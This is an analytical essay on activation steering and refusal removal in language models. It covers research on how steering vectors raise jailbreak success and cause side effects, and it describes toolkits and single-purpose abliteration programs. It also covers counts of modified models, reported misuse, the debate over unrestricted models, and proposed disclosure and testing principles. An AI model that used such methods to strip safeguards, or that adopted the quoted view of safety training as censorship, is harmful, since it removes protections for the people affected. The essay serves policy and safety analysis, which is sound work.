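Another approach is to change the data used to build the vector. A compliance vector made only from harmless instructions contains no information about when the model should still refuse. Xiong and colleagues replaced half of those instructions with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. In Llama-3, the attack success rate was 5 per cent with the new vector, 36 per cent with the old one and 4 per cent without steering. Needless refusals fell from 2 per cent without steering to 1 per cent with the new vector and zero with the old one. Under the automated attack, the success rate was 76 per cent with the new vector, 93 per cent with the old one and 73 per cent without steering.

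This result suggests that safety examples can solve the problem with almost no downside, but Xiong and colleagues tried them on only one model. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, a March 2026 conference paper, Goyal and Daumé III tested the idea more widely and got worse results. They applied five steering methods to four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce needless refusals. In each case they either added examples of proper refusals or used a method that already protects proper refusals.

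The steered models mostly remained as safe as before on plain harmful requests but became less safe on requests disguised with jailbreak prompts. On the disguised requests, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score, where 1 would mean no harmful answers, fell from 0.55 before steering to between 0.25 and 0.36 afterwards. The other three models' scores also fell, usually by 0.05 to 0.18. Wang and colleagues' method, designed to separate false refusals from proper ones, kept refusals of plain harmful requests almost intact but still lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the disguised requests by 0.25.

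Goyal and Daumé III offer a plausible explanation. A jailbreak prompt disguises a harmful request as a harmless one, and in their measurements the disguised requests had activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will therefore also make it more willing to answer disguised ones. Examples of plain harmful requests don't prevent this, because their activations lie elsewhere. Adding disguised requests to the examples might help, though new disguises could still get through.

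### Other side effects

Refusals are only one thing that steering can change unintentionally. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered three models to reduce hallucinations, to reduce bias or to increase harmful answers, then looked for changes in everything else. They used 17 datasets and summarised the unintended changes as

E = √[(1/n) Σ (y′ − y)²]

where y and y′ are the scores on one test before and after steering, and n is the number of tests of traits they had not tried to steer. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the plain average is a loss of 1 point, but E is about 7.

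Reasoning changed least, by less than 2 per cent on average. Goyal and Daumé III likewise found that most methods preserved general knowledge, mathematics and fluency. Social behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging users to keep talking, changed much more, as did moral and political judgement. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed these changes. For example, reducing one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

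Conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a request meets some condition, can limit such effects. Siu and colleagues found that it usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions that reveal bias look much like ordinary ones, so the software steered too often. Even with conditional steering, an attempt to reduce hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B left the model more biased, worse at moral judgement and more likely to answer harmful requests.

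### Testing each configuration

Nobody can yet predict these effects reliably, and a developer can learn little about them from a safety test of the original model, so the developer has to measure them in the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and testing the steered model before release, then again whenever the vector, its strength or its place in the model changes.

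The damage can rise suddenly as steering gets stronger. In Li and Kasneci's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, weak steering raised attack success on plain requests by 0.4 points, and tripling the strength raised it by 24.4 points. A provider that tests a feature only at its default setting therefore learns little about the effects of higher strengths, which customers can use unless the provider caps them.

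The measured effect also depends on which attacks are tested. With strong steering, attack success against Qwen2.5-14B rose by 5 points on plain requests and by 48 under one type of attack. The conciseness vector made Qwen2.5-7B 21 points more resistant to one type of attack and 26 points more vulnerable to another. A developer who tested only the first type would have concluded that steering for conciseness made the model safer.

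A perfect score on a small test also leaves considerable uncertainty. If a steered model refuses all of 100 randomly chosen harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A company with one or two fixed vectors can run several thousand requests at modest expense. A hosted service that lets customers combine features at any strength can't test every combination in advance, so it has to restrict the choices or rely on output filters.

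## Whether easier tools lower the barrier to removing refusals

Before 2024, removing an open-weight model's refusals for good usually meant retraining the model. In 2026 a person can run a program that does the job automatically, or download a copy that someone else has already modified. Convenient steering toolkits might push this trend further and so lead to more misuse. That conclusion rests on four premises:

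1. The tools reduce the work of removing refusals.
2. The reduction is large compared with what people could already do.
3. As a result, more people use models without refusals.
4. Some of those people cause harm that they would not have caused otherwise.

The argument that easier tools increase harm assumes that they save work, that they bring in more people, and that some of those people cause harm. It fails if any of these claims is false. A tool might save experts an hour without helping anyone else, or it might attract thousands of new users who want nothing worse than explicit fiction. There is good evidence that some tools save a lot of work, weaker evidence that they bring in more people, and mostly anecdotal evidence of harm.

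### Five parts of the barrier

The barrier to removing refusals consists of the skill, time, money and computing power required, and the difficulty of getting a model that has already been modified. Some of these have fallen much further than others.

Removing refusals takes much less skill and time than it used to. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, says in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, that the work once required a senior data scientist at a leading lab. Now, he says, anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can do it. Schwartz sells security services, so he has a reason to stress the danger, but the law firm Akerman similarly reports that the underlying research has been public since 2024 and that a newer program has automated the process, which now requires no specialist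 knowledge and takes minutes on consumer hardware.

Removing refusals already cost little in 2024. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing cost was less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. This covers only the modification, and the person still needs a machine that can run the modified model.

Hardware is still an obstacle for the largest models. Even if each of GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters is heavily compressed to half a byte, the model needs about 160 gigabytes of memory. A $400 laptop typically has 8 or 16, so Schwartz's laptop can modify and run only small models. Removing refusals adds no knowledge or skill, so someone with a cheap laptop is limited to what a small model can already do. Using a large model requires buying expensive hardware or renting it, which usually means opening an account with a company that can ask questions. This protection will weaken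 as small models improve.

Access to a finished copy matters most for people without technical skills, because they don't need to know how to remove refusals themselves. One expert can modify a model once and publish it for everyone. Some businesses now sell access to modified models. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a start-up in Palo Alto that built a model on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The company promotes it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, tasks that other models decline. If a company like this runs the model on its own servers, its customers don't need powerful hardware, but the company can check who they are.

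### What the tools make easier

Xu and colleagues report that EasySteer runs 10.8 to 22.3 times as fast as earlier steering frameworks. They measured this with a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, writing long answers to many mathematics questions at once on one professional graphics card. EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens a second, compared with 653 for pyreft and 317 for repeng, two older toolkits. With short answers, it was 6 to 14 times as fast.

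For a single user, the speed difference is much smaller. When handling one request at a time, EasySteer was about 1.6 to 2 times as fast as competing tools, and a long answer took 26 seconds instead of 41 to 58. Waiting an extra half a minute is unlikely to deter someone who wants an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

Much of EasySteer's measured speed comes from vLLM, the open-source engine on which Xu and colleagues built it and which providers use to answer many customers at once. Without steering, vLLM produced 7,563 tokens a second in the same test, so adding EasySteer slowed it by about 6 per cent. The older toolkits ran on software that was not designed for this kind of load. EasySteer therefore offers steering at nearly the normal speed of a commercial service, which is valuable to a company with thousands of customers. It could also help someone who wants harmful text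 in bulk, such as a gang running many scam conversations at once, but it does little for a person asking a single question on a laptop.

Novices are more likely to benefit from EasySteer's library and web interface. The library has ready-made vectors and worked examples in eight areas: safety, reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness, language, sentiment, personality and style. The safety material covers controlling refusals, resisting jailbreaks and reducing toxic text. Each example goes from preparing the data to applying the vector and describes the expected results.

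The web interface lets people try a vector, adjust its strength and compare steered and unsteered answers side by side, in English or Chinese. They can also search for labelled SAE features or make new vectors. One of the paper's examples applies a happiness vector to a request to comfort someone whose dog has died. The steered model begins with sympathy and then calls the loss of a pet "a very special and joyful occasion". A beginner who used a tool like this for a few minutes would learn what steering is and how it can go wrong.

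The published safety example makes a model more likely to refuse. The model normally writes a romantic story on request, but it declines when the vector is added. Reversing the vector's sign should have roughly the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this dual use and say they did not develop the toolkit to circumvent safeguards.

The EasySteer paper claims that the toolkit "significantly lowers barriers" to steering research and opens it to researchers without specialised backgrounds. That is plausible, but the paper's experiments measured speed and steering effects, and did not compare how long beginners take to complete a task with and without the toolkit. A beginner still has to install the software and find a machine that can run the model.

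Miehling and colleagues make a similar claim for IBM's AI Steerability 360, but about developing and evaluating steering methods. Their toolkit is a library for Python programmers. To steer a trait, the programmer supplies pairs of contrasting examples, and the library computes the vector and applies it. Its distinctive feature is that it helps programmers compare methods. A programmer can run one task at a range of strengths and chart the benefits and drawbacks of each. Miehling and colleagues did this with a method that makes a model pay more attention to its instructions. Moderate strength helped, but higher strengths made the answers worse and the model less able to follow its instructions.

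Such charts are very useful to a developer who wants to know whether a formatting vector has also weakened refusals, since the toolkit can help measure side effects of this kind. They offer little to someone who only wants a model to stop refusing. Better tools can therefore reduce accidental harm even if they make deliberate misuse slightly easier.

The best-known program built only to remove refusals was written by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. According to Michigan Public, it needs almost no input from the user and can finish in a few minutes. In a general toolkit, by contrast, removing refusals is one of many uses, and the user has to choose it, set it up and check that the model still works. Weidmann's program automates those steps and saves the result as a lasting edit to the model.

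| Route | What the user needs, besides a computer that can run the model | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| EasySteer | A ready-made vector, or examples for making one | A model steered while it runs |
| AI Steerability 360 | Examples and some programming | A steered model, and comparisons between methods |
| A program that only removes refusals | Almost nothing | A permanently edited model |
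| A finished modified model | Nothing | A permanently edited model |

Easier tools reduce the work of removing refusals, but the case is much stronger for single-purpose programs than for steering toolkits. A policy that treated the two alike would burden much ordinary research and do little about the programs that save misusers the most effort.

### Compared with what was already possible

Marginal risk is the risk a tool or publication adds beyond what was already possible. Arditi and colleagues rely on this idea in the ethics statement of their 2024 paper. They concede that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals from open-weight models, but they do not believe it substantially changes the risk of releasing such models.

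Their main reason is that people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. In 2023, several teams showed that further training on harmful examples undoes a model's refusals with little loss of ability, and even harmless examples can weaken them. The newer method is simpler, since it needs neither further training nor a collection of harmful answers, but a determined person with some technical skill could already get the same result without it.

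Arditi and colleagues compared the method with several other attacks on a standard set of 159 harmful requests, and it performed well but did not stand out. In two Qwen models it succeeded 79 and 84 per cent of the time, about as often as an older attack that has to tailor its wording to each request. In three Llama-2 models it succeeded 4 to 23 per cent of the time, against 28 to 36 for the older attack. The Llama-2 figures understate the danger, because the method worked far better there under conditions closer to those of someone running a private copy. The method also has the practical advantage that a model needs to be edited only once, while an attack on the wording must start again with each new request.

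The fine-tuning argument is sound, but only for people who could have fine-tuned a model. Everyone else would otherwise be unable to remove refusals at all. A simpler method can therefore add some risk from amateurs, especially once another developer has automated it, even if it adds almost nothing to the risk from experts.

Judging each step separately can also understate their combined effect. The 2024 method was a modest improvement on fine-tuning, automating it was a modest help to anyone who could already follow the paper, and publishing finished models was a modest convenience for anyone who could already run the program. If each step cut the necessary effort by three-quarters, the total would fall to a sixty-fourth of the original, even though each developer could truthfully have said that earlier work had already removed most of the effort. Marginal risk is still the right measure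 for deciding about one publication, but it is a poor guide to the combined effect of a series.

Arditi and colleagues were also judging the models of 2024. They wrote that year that the risk of misuse from those models might be relatively low, but that it could become significant as models improved. Saving a little effort matters more when the unlocked model can write working exploits. By November 2026 Arditi was less sure. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI publication *Transformer* about whether modified models belong on a public platform.

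Other ways of getting past refusals have also become easier, so any single method adds less risk. Akerman cites research in *Nature Communications* (2026) in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, overcame other models' refusals through conversation. They succeeded 97 per cent of the time, with no human involvement after the first instruction. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, simple techniques already got past its refusals most of the time. Stokel-Walker adds that in separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once Anthropic's researchers had removed its restrictions. The two sets of tests may not be comparable, but they suggest that for this model, removing refusals mostly makes compliance more reliable and saves the user effort.

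EasySteer seems to add very little to the risk of people deliberately removing refusals. Miehling and colleagues list ten tools for changing a model's internal activity, including EasySteer, and the oldest date from 2022. It is also easier to download a compliant model than to make one by steering. EasySteer is more likely to add risk through accidents. It makes steering fast enough for commercial use, which could lead more companies to offer steered models to the public without checking whether they still refuse harmful requests. It is much easier to ask companies to run such checks than to ask anonymous attackers.

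### How many people do it

Hugging Face, the platform where most developers share open-weight models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, according to Michigan Public. In 2024 there were about 600. This rise is the most striking evidence that easier methods lead more people to remove refusals, but it needs careful interpretation.

Part of the rise in abliterated models probably comes from people switching methods. Michigan Public cites research by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways. Some uploaders who would once have fine-tuned a model presumably abliterate it instead. Suppose that in 2024 the platform had 600 abliterated models and 3,000 fine-tuned for the same purpose, and that it now has 6,000 and 5,000. The abliterated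 models would have increased tenfold, but the total only about threefold. Without the 2024 figure for the other methods, nobody can say how much of the growth is new activity. The number of open-weight models suitable for editing has also grown.

Two other counts can't extend the series because they measure different things. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026, but that figure covers three labels, including "uncensored", which people also apply to models modified by other means. The extra 500 may reflect this wider definition rather than two months of growth. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched 8,608 repositories, or project pages, on the same platform for uncensored models. It describes a growing population of them, so the growth began before 2026. Alice's research dates the rising popularity of Weidmann's program to February 2026, so the program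 can't have started the trend, though it may have sped it up.

The number of listings is also a poor measure of how many people use these models. One enthusiast can upload dozens of models, and the same modified model may appear several times in different compressed formats for different computers. Stokel-Walker found one uploader with several models advertised as unrestricted. Downloads may vary widely between listings. Download counts would be better evidence, but one person may download a file repeatedly, and automated systems download files too. Once a model is on someone's computer, its developer can't see whether or how often that person uses it.

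A label also doesn't prove how a model behaves. The uploader mentioned above claims that one modified version of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Other copies may refuse more, or may have lost abilities in the editing, but a count of labels doesn't reflect these differences.

These counts don't show whether steering toolkits have led to more refusal removal. They cover models on Hugging Face, which are files with altered weights, and steering normally leaves nothing to upload. NCITE's research suggests that direct editing is now the most common way to make these models. A lasting edit can have the same effect as steering, but an uploader doesn't need EasySteer or IBM's library to make one. The counts would also miss anyone who uses a steering toolkit privately to suppress refusals.

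More people probably use models without refusals now than in 2024. More copies are available with refusals already removed, using them takes no special skill, and the models are better and therefore more useful. The size of any increase is unknown, as is the extent to which the tools contributed to it.

Even a reliable count of users would not give the number of misusers. Suppose 1,000 people can get a model without refusals before a tool appears, and 10,000 can afterwards. If 50 of the original group would use it for serious harm and only 10 of the newcomers would, the tool has multiplied users by ten but misusers by only 1.2. One would expect this pattern if the people most determined to do harm were also the most willing to put up with difficult software. The number of misusers could grow much more if lack of skill had been holding back many people with bad intentions. This second possibility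 is more worrying, and listings can't rule it out.

### Evidence of harm

The known cases show that people with criminal or violent aims are interested in modified models. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists, found the message. Alice's researchers found a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI and asked how to get round a model's safeguards. Another user recommended Weidmann's program. Several accounts on the social network X reported making pornography with abliterated models.

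None of the cases in the story is a completed attack. The person who posted the chat-room message may have been boasting, and the message does not show which model they used or whether its answer was correct. The forum exchange is a recommendation, and nobody knows whether the first user followed it or made any calls. The pornography may have been legal.

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, is more concerned about the encouragement modified models give than the information they provide. He describes models that respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and he worries about the effect on an isolated person. Encouragement doesn't require a capable model. A small one on a cheap laptop could provide it, so the memory limits that keep amateurs from running the largest models don't prevent this harm.

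*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) presents a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley founded. The benchmark separates a model's disposition, meaning its readiness to help with terrorism, from operational uplift, meaning how far that help would advance an attack. Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal, that the pilot results for ordinary models were already poor and that the abliterated models had almost no safeguards left. This is strong evidence about disposition, though the result is expected because the purpose of abliteration is to remove refusals. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, because a model that agrees to everything can still give answers that are wrong, vague or available in any library.

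The same caution applies to demonstrations. In April 2026 NCITE showed abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives, and one of the members, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, later warned that people could use such software to build weapons of mass destruction. It is alarming to see a model accept such a request, but only a specialist could judge whether the answer would work, and it would take a controlled comparison to judge whether it helps a novice more than a search engine does.

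For cyberattacks there is better evidence of real ability. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known flaws in web browsers in 12 per cent of attempts in Anthropic's tests. That sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

Attempts on the same flaw are not really independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing. The true figure for any one flaw may therefore be far lower or higher. The flaws in the test were already known, and up-to-date browsers usually protect against them. Even so, this model would give an attacker practical help as well as a willingness to talk.

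The lack of documented attacks involving modified models is fairly reassuring about frequent mass-casualty attacks, but it is almost no evidence about fraud, harassment or small intrusions. People run these models on their own computers, with no provider to keep records, so investigators might never learn that a model was involved. A fraud victim has no way of knowing what software wrote the message. But investigators often seize computers after serious violence, so if modified models had played a part in many such attacks, some examples should have come out by now.

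Michigan Public reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to make fake sexual images of children, despite the chatbots' safeguards. Some people who misuse a modified model would have done the same harm with an ordinary one, so that harm does not count towards the marginal risk. The modified model offers them privacy and reliability. Privacy may matter more than the missing refusals to someone who expects the police to ask a chatbot company for its records, but an unmodified open-weight model also provides that privacy.

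The fourth premise is therefore plausible but unproved. In a useful experiment, researchers would randomly assign novices to use a modified model, the original model or a search engine on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. If the modified model's users did no better than the others, the modified model would add little risk for that kind of task, however many copies people had downloaded. The experiment would not measure the encouragement that worries Hunter, and researchers would need to repeat it as models improve.

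### The case for unrestricted access

Many people have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Schwartz, despite his warnings, mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Hunter suggests that police could use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. The start-up in Palo Alto is betting that security professionals will pay for such a model. These benefits should be weighed against the harms, and a count of modified models includes those made for these legitimate uses.

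Weidmann goes further and defends unrestricted models for everyone. He calls safety training "censorship", and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". He sees AI as a way to process and retrieve information, much like a search engine, and thinks criminals use it because it is useful, just as everyone else does.

The comparison works well for questions of fact, where a refusal often withholds something the user could find in a few minutes. It works less well when a model writes and tests an exploit, because that takes skill beyond finding a document. Calling something a tool also doesn't settle how freely people should distribute it. Societies treat kitchen knives and explosives differently, even though both have honest uses, because one person can do more damage with explosives.

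He also told NPR that a handful of companies decide what their models may discuss, which he believes creates a stifling intellectual climate. He fears that the existing distribution of power will become permanent if powerful people have unrestricted models while everyone else has restricted ones. He is working to keep his program available in case platforms such as Hugging Face take modified models down.

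This is the more serious argument, because it would hold even if someone proved that modified models cause some harm. A company's refusals reflect its commercial and legal worries as well as the public interest, and the people they affect have no vote on them. But Weidmann's remedy only partly addresses the problem. Removing refusals from an open-weight model doesn't give the public the most advanced closed models, which are still some months ahead, or the computing power to run the largest open ones, so governments and big companies would keep much of their advantage.

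Removing refusals is also a much broader remedy than most of the complaints require. A historian who wants frank answers about a massacre, or a nurse who wants to know about overdoses, needs a model with fewer mistaken refusals, not one that will help write ransomware. Better training or more precise steering could serve both, although existing methods for reducing mistaken refusals still tend to weaken some of the proper ones. Security researchers do need help with attacks, and a provider could give it to them after checking who they are. Weidmann would presumably object that the same small group of companies would then decide who counts as a security researcher.

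In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, points to a possible middle position. He accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everybody. On this view, people could remain free to modify models for their own use, and any restrictions would apply to mass distribution. Experts would lose little, since they can make their own copies. But a single-purpose program that needs almost no skill makes that difference smaller, because anyone who can run it no longer needs to find a finished copy.

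## Research-only use, disclosure to users and compliance: the proposed principles

People who remain free to modify models may still owe something to those their changes affect. Xu and colleagues address this in the ethics statement of the EasySteer paper. They describe the toolkit as mainly a research tool for improving model safety, and they set out three principles for responsible deployment:

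1. **Research focus:** people should use steering only for "legitimate research and safety-enhancing applications".
2. **Transparency:** they must explicitly tell end users about any change to a model's behaviour.
3. **Compliance:** every application must follow the relevant ethical guidelines and laws.

Each principle is a single sentence, and Xu and colleagues don't specify who has to act, who should check compliance or what happens to someone who ignores the principles. The table fills these gaps with the most natural reading of the text.

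| Principle | Who must follow it | What they must do | Who could check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research focus | Anyone who steers a model | Keep to research and safety work | An employer, university or hosting provider, if one is involved | No stated penalty, though an employer or provider may apply its own rules |
| Transparency | Anyone who steers a model that other people use | Tell those people about the change | Staff, auditors and, to a limited extent, users | No stated penalty, though customers may complain or leave |
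| Compliance | Anyone who builds an application with steering | Follow existing rules | Courts, regulators and ethics boards | Whatever the existing rule provides |

The principles appear in the paper but not in the toolkit's open-source licence, so someone can install the software without seeing them. They can still influence people who care about professional norms. For example, an engineer who wants time to test a steered model before launch can tell a manager that the toolkit's developers call for responsible use.

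### Research-only use and "production-ready" steering

The research-only principle, taken literally, conflicts with the rest of the EasySteer paper. Xu and colleagues write in the abstract that EasySteer turns steering into a "production-ready capability". They criticise an older toolkit for handling only one request at a time, which they say limits its use in deployment. Their library also covers emotional tone, role-play and creative writing, which are not obviously research or safety work.

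On the most charitable reading, "production-ready" describes the quality of the engineering. Safety work also needs fast and reliable software, because a vector that reduces false answers is no use if it makes a live service too slow. In one of the paper's experiments, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from about 51 to 63 per cent. A company that used this steering in a product would be deploying a safety-enhancing application, which the principle allows. Xu and colleagues also present the principles as guidance for deployment, so they can hardly have meant to forbid all deployment.

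This reading doesn't cover another use the paper promotes, which is steering a model to shorten its written reasoning. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 40 per cent less and its accuracy rose from 79.6 to 82.3 per cent. A larger model wrote 13 per cent less, but its accuracy fell from 90.3 to 88.5 per cent. A company would do this mainly to save money, which is neither research nor safety work. The principle permits it only if "legitimate" covers any harmless purpose, in which case the principle amounts to a request not to misuse steering. Xu and colleagues probably meant something close to that.

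On the narrow reading of research-only use, an accounting software firm that steers a model to write its answers in JSON would have to stop, while a university could use the same vector in an experiment. But a vector that weakens refusals, as Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector did in Llama-2, weakens them whatever it is used for. The danger depends more on who can send requests to the model. Weak refusals matter little in a closed system that reads only the firm's own invoices, and much more in a public chatbot.

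The principle more easily accommodates a paid security tester who steers a copy of a client's chatbot to look for weaknesses, because the work, though paid, should make the chatbot safer. But it doesn't require the tester to delete the modified copy after the job or keep it away from other people, so the client would have to put such conditions in the contract.

A hobbyist who makes a small model talk like a pirate has no institution, research plan or safety aim. If curiosity is enough to make this research, removing a model's refusals to see what happens is also research. Requiring users to belong to an institution would exclude someone who removes refusals out of curiosity, but it would also exclude serious independent researchers and wouldn't stop a student from misusing a university account. Whatever the rule, nobody can see what the hobbyist does at home.

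A rule based on effects would handle these cases better than one based on purpose. Anyone could steer a model for a lawful purpose, but they would have to test its refusals before offering it to others. Someone who deliberately weakened refusals would also need a good reason and would have to control who could use the result. Under this rule, the accounting firm would run a safety test, the tester would keep the modified copy private, and the hobbyist could carry on.

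### Disclosure to end users

People who talk to a steered model can't see its activations and may have no unsteered version to compare it with. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) describe a system that chooses for each prompt which layers to steer. They warn that this could make steering towards a harmful trait more effective and harder to notice, "a form of covert behaviour manipulation".

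Their ethics statement is more specific than EasySteer's. They recommend that a deployer tell users about the steering and record which layers it steered, and how strongly, for every output. The system should not steer when it is unsure which direction to choose, a choice it got wrong in 3.4 per cent of their tests. The deployer should also test safety for its own application and traits.

If the company keeps the record honestly, an auditor can compare it with the company's public description. An outsider has much less evidence. If the company uses an open-weight model, a user could put the same questions to the original and look for differences. These would suggest that someone had changed the model, but they could come from fine-tuning or a hidden instruction rather than steering.

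Companies can change a chatbot's behaviour through steering, prompting or training, which makes it hard to say what they have to disclose. A company that steers its chatbot towards a warmer personality could get much the same result by adding a written instruction to be friendly, and few people would expect it to announce that instruction. The wording of EasySteer's principle, "any behavioral modifications", seems to cover both. It would also cover the ordinary training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and users would learn nothing from a notice about training they already assume took place.

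It makes more sense to disclose changes that would surprise users or affect their decisions, whatever method produced them. One of EasySteer's examples shows such a change. When the unsteered model is asked whether it would like to become President of the United States, it answers that it is an AI without personal desires. With a personality vector, it says yes and mentions its leadership skills. A lonely user could easily take a steered expression of affection seriously, so the company should tell users that it designed the personality.

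If steering a model's personality also affects its safety, users should be told about both. According to *PERSONA* (2026), a paper on personality steering, safety training stopped the model from taking on openly harmful traits such as self-interest, but traits such as carelessness and inventiveness got past its safety constraints. A company could therefore truthfully advertise an "inventive" assistant without telling users, or even knowing, that steering had made it less safe.

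A provider that deliberately reduces refusals still needs account checks and filters, even if it openly describes the change. If it runs a service for nurses, a notice helps them understand why the model answers frankly about overdoses, and lets a school choose a different service. But people with bad intentions can use the same notice to find the model. It also does nothing for the victim of a fraud that the model helped to plan, because the victim never used the service.

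Disclosure achieves nothing when someone modifies a model for private use. A person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model and uses it alone is its only end user and already knows about the change, so the transparency principle is satisfied even if they go on to write scam messages. The people who receive the messages read the model's output but don't use the model, so the principle doesn't require anyone to tell them about the change. The principle starts to matter only if the person shares the model with someone who doesn't know it was modified.

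### What a useful notice would contain

Telling users only that a model is steered is accurate but nearly useless. A better notice would also explain what the steering is for, how strong it is, how the steered model did in safety tests and what side effects the company knows about. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides evidence that companies could easily get several of these details wrong.

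Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to increase or decrease seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. In each case, Raj looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on any of three tests of general ability. Raj then tested the chosen strength on new questions. When the permitted loss was 1 percentage point, only 9 of the 24 chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. When it was 3 points, 40 of 55 did. The criteria were strict, so some of the failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage.

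A company should report both the purpose of its steering and what the steering achieved. When Raj's models wrote free answers, steering them towards hallucination and steering them away from it both raised the average hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, on a scale from 0 to 4. A company that relied on multiple-choice tests might therefore announce that it had reduced hallucinations when its customers were seeing slightly more of them. This result comes from only 24 prompts per model, with another language model as the judge, but it is a good reason to test a model in the form in which people will use it.

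Nelwan and Wicaksono found a similar problem with a simple method that steered the same five layers for every prompt. In 2,400 tests, it turned 249 answers away from the intended trait and only 228 towards it.

**Strength.** The multiplier α means little by itself, because steering vectors and activations vary in length. Raj uses a relative measure instead:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the model's activations at the layer where the software adds it. If α = 2, ‖v‖ = 3 and r = 60, then η = 0.1, so the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. In Raj's experiments, η correlated with damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82).

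The effect also depends on the layer where the software adds the vector. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3-8B towards conscientiousness one layer at a time. Steering at some layers made the model more conscientious, while steering at others made it less conscientious than it was without steering. A provider that moves a vector to a different layer should therefore update the notice along with its tests.

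**Safety tests and side effects.** The notice should identify the tests, because a model can pass some and get worse at others. Raj tested the settings with a 3-point limit on 64 mathematics problems that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. A company running only the original three tests might have told its users that steering did not affect the model's abilities. Raj concludes that a useful claim about steering must specify both the behaviour it targets and the abilities it was designed to protect.

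The tests also have to cover the company's own combination of model and trait. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 942 cases in which steering severely damaged the fluency of a model's text, and 915 of them involved a single trait in a single model. A company using that combination would learn little from tests of other combinations.

An imaginary company might write:

> We steer this assistant towards a warmer tone, using a push about 5 per cent as large as its typical activations. In our tests it answered 31 of 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 12 before steering. It agrees with mistaken users more often and makes slightly more arithmetic errors. We last tested it in November 2026.

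Most users would care about the middle two sentences, so the company could show those in the chat window and put the rest on a linked page. A provider that has reduced refusals may want to leave out technical details. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) has a similar policy for research. It releases code but withholds vectors and exact settings that people could use to weaken a model's safeguards. A provider can likewise publish its test results without the vector.

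### Compliance with law and ethical guidelines

The compliance principle adds little to what people already have to do. Fraud committed with a steered model is already illegal, and university researchers already answer to ethics boards. Xu and colleagues don't name any law or guideline, so developers have to work out themselves which ones apply, including any legal duties of transparency.

The other two principles can go further than the law. The narrow reading of research-only use bars a company from steering a model to write invoices in JSON, which is normally legal. The disclosure principle may also cover changes in tone that no law requires a company to announce. But nobody is responsible for enforcing the principles where they are stricter than the law. A detailed ethical guideline could help by specifying which tests developers should run and what they should publish, and customers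 could then write it into their contracts.

### What other steering papers ask for

Ethics statements and similar passages in other steering papers from 2026 suggest what such a guideline might include. The papers discussed here are only examples, so they don't show how common each request is.

Some proposals call for output filters. Morise recommends checking the finished text, and *PERSONA* recommends this too, along with avoiding or limiting traits known to weaken safety. A hosted service can follow this advice, and outsiders can test the result by sending it harmful requests. But a filter doesn't cover copies of the model that people run themselves.

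Other papers recommend that developers test for side effects. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, want this done before steering is used in public products. They took models that answer questions about images and steered them to ask for clarification or give several possible answers when a question was ambiguous. Together with a written instruction, the steering produced this behaviour on 86 per cent of ambiguous questions, but also on 66 per cent of clear ones. Adding a program that first checked whether the question was ambiguous reduced these rates to 74 per cent and 17 per cent. A test with only ambiguous questions would have missed the improvement on clear ones and favoured the version without the program.

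Riedler and colleagues also recommend checking a model's factual accuracy separately from its behaviour, since it can list several possible answers and get them wrong. Raj asks for broader monitoring and safety limits suited to the task, and warns that passing his benchmarks does not guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

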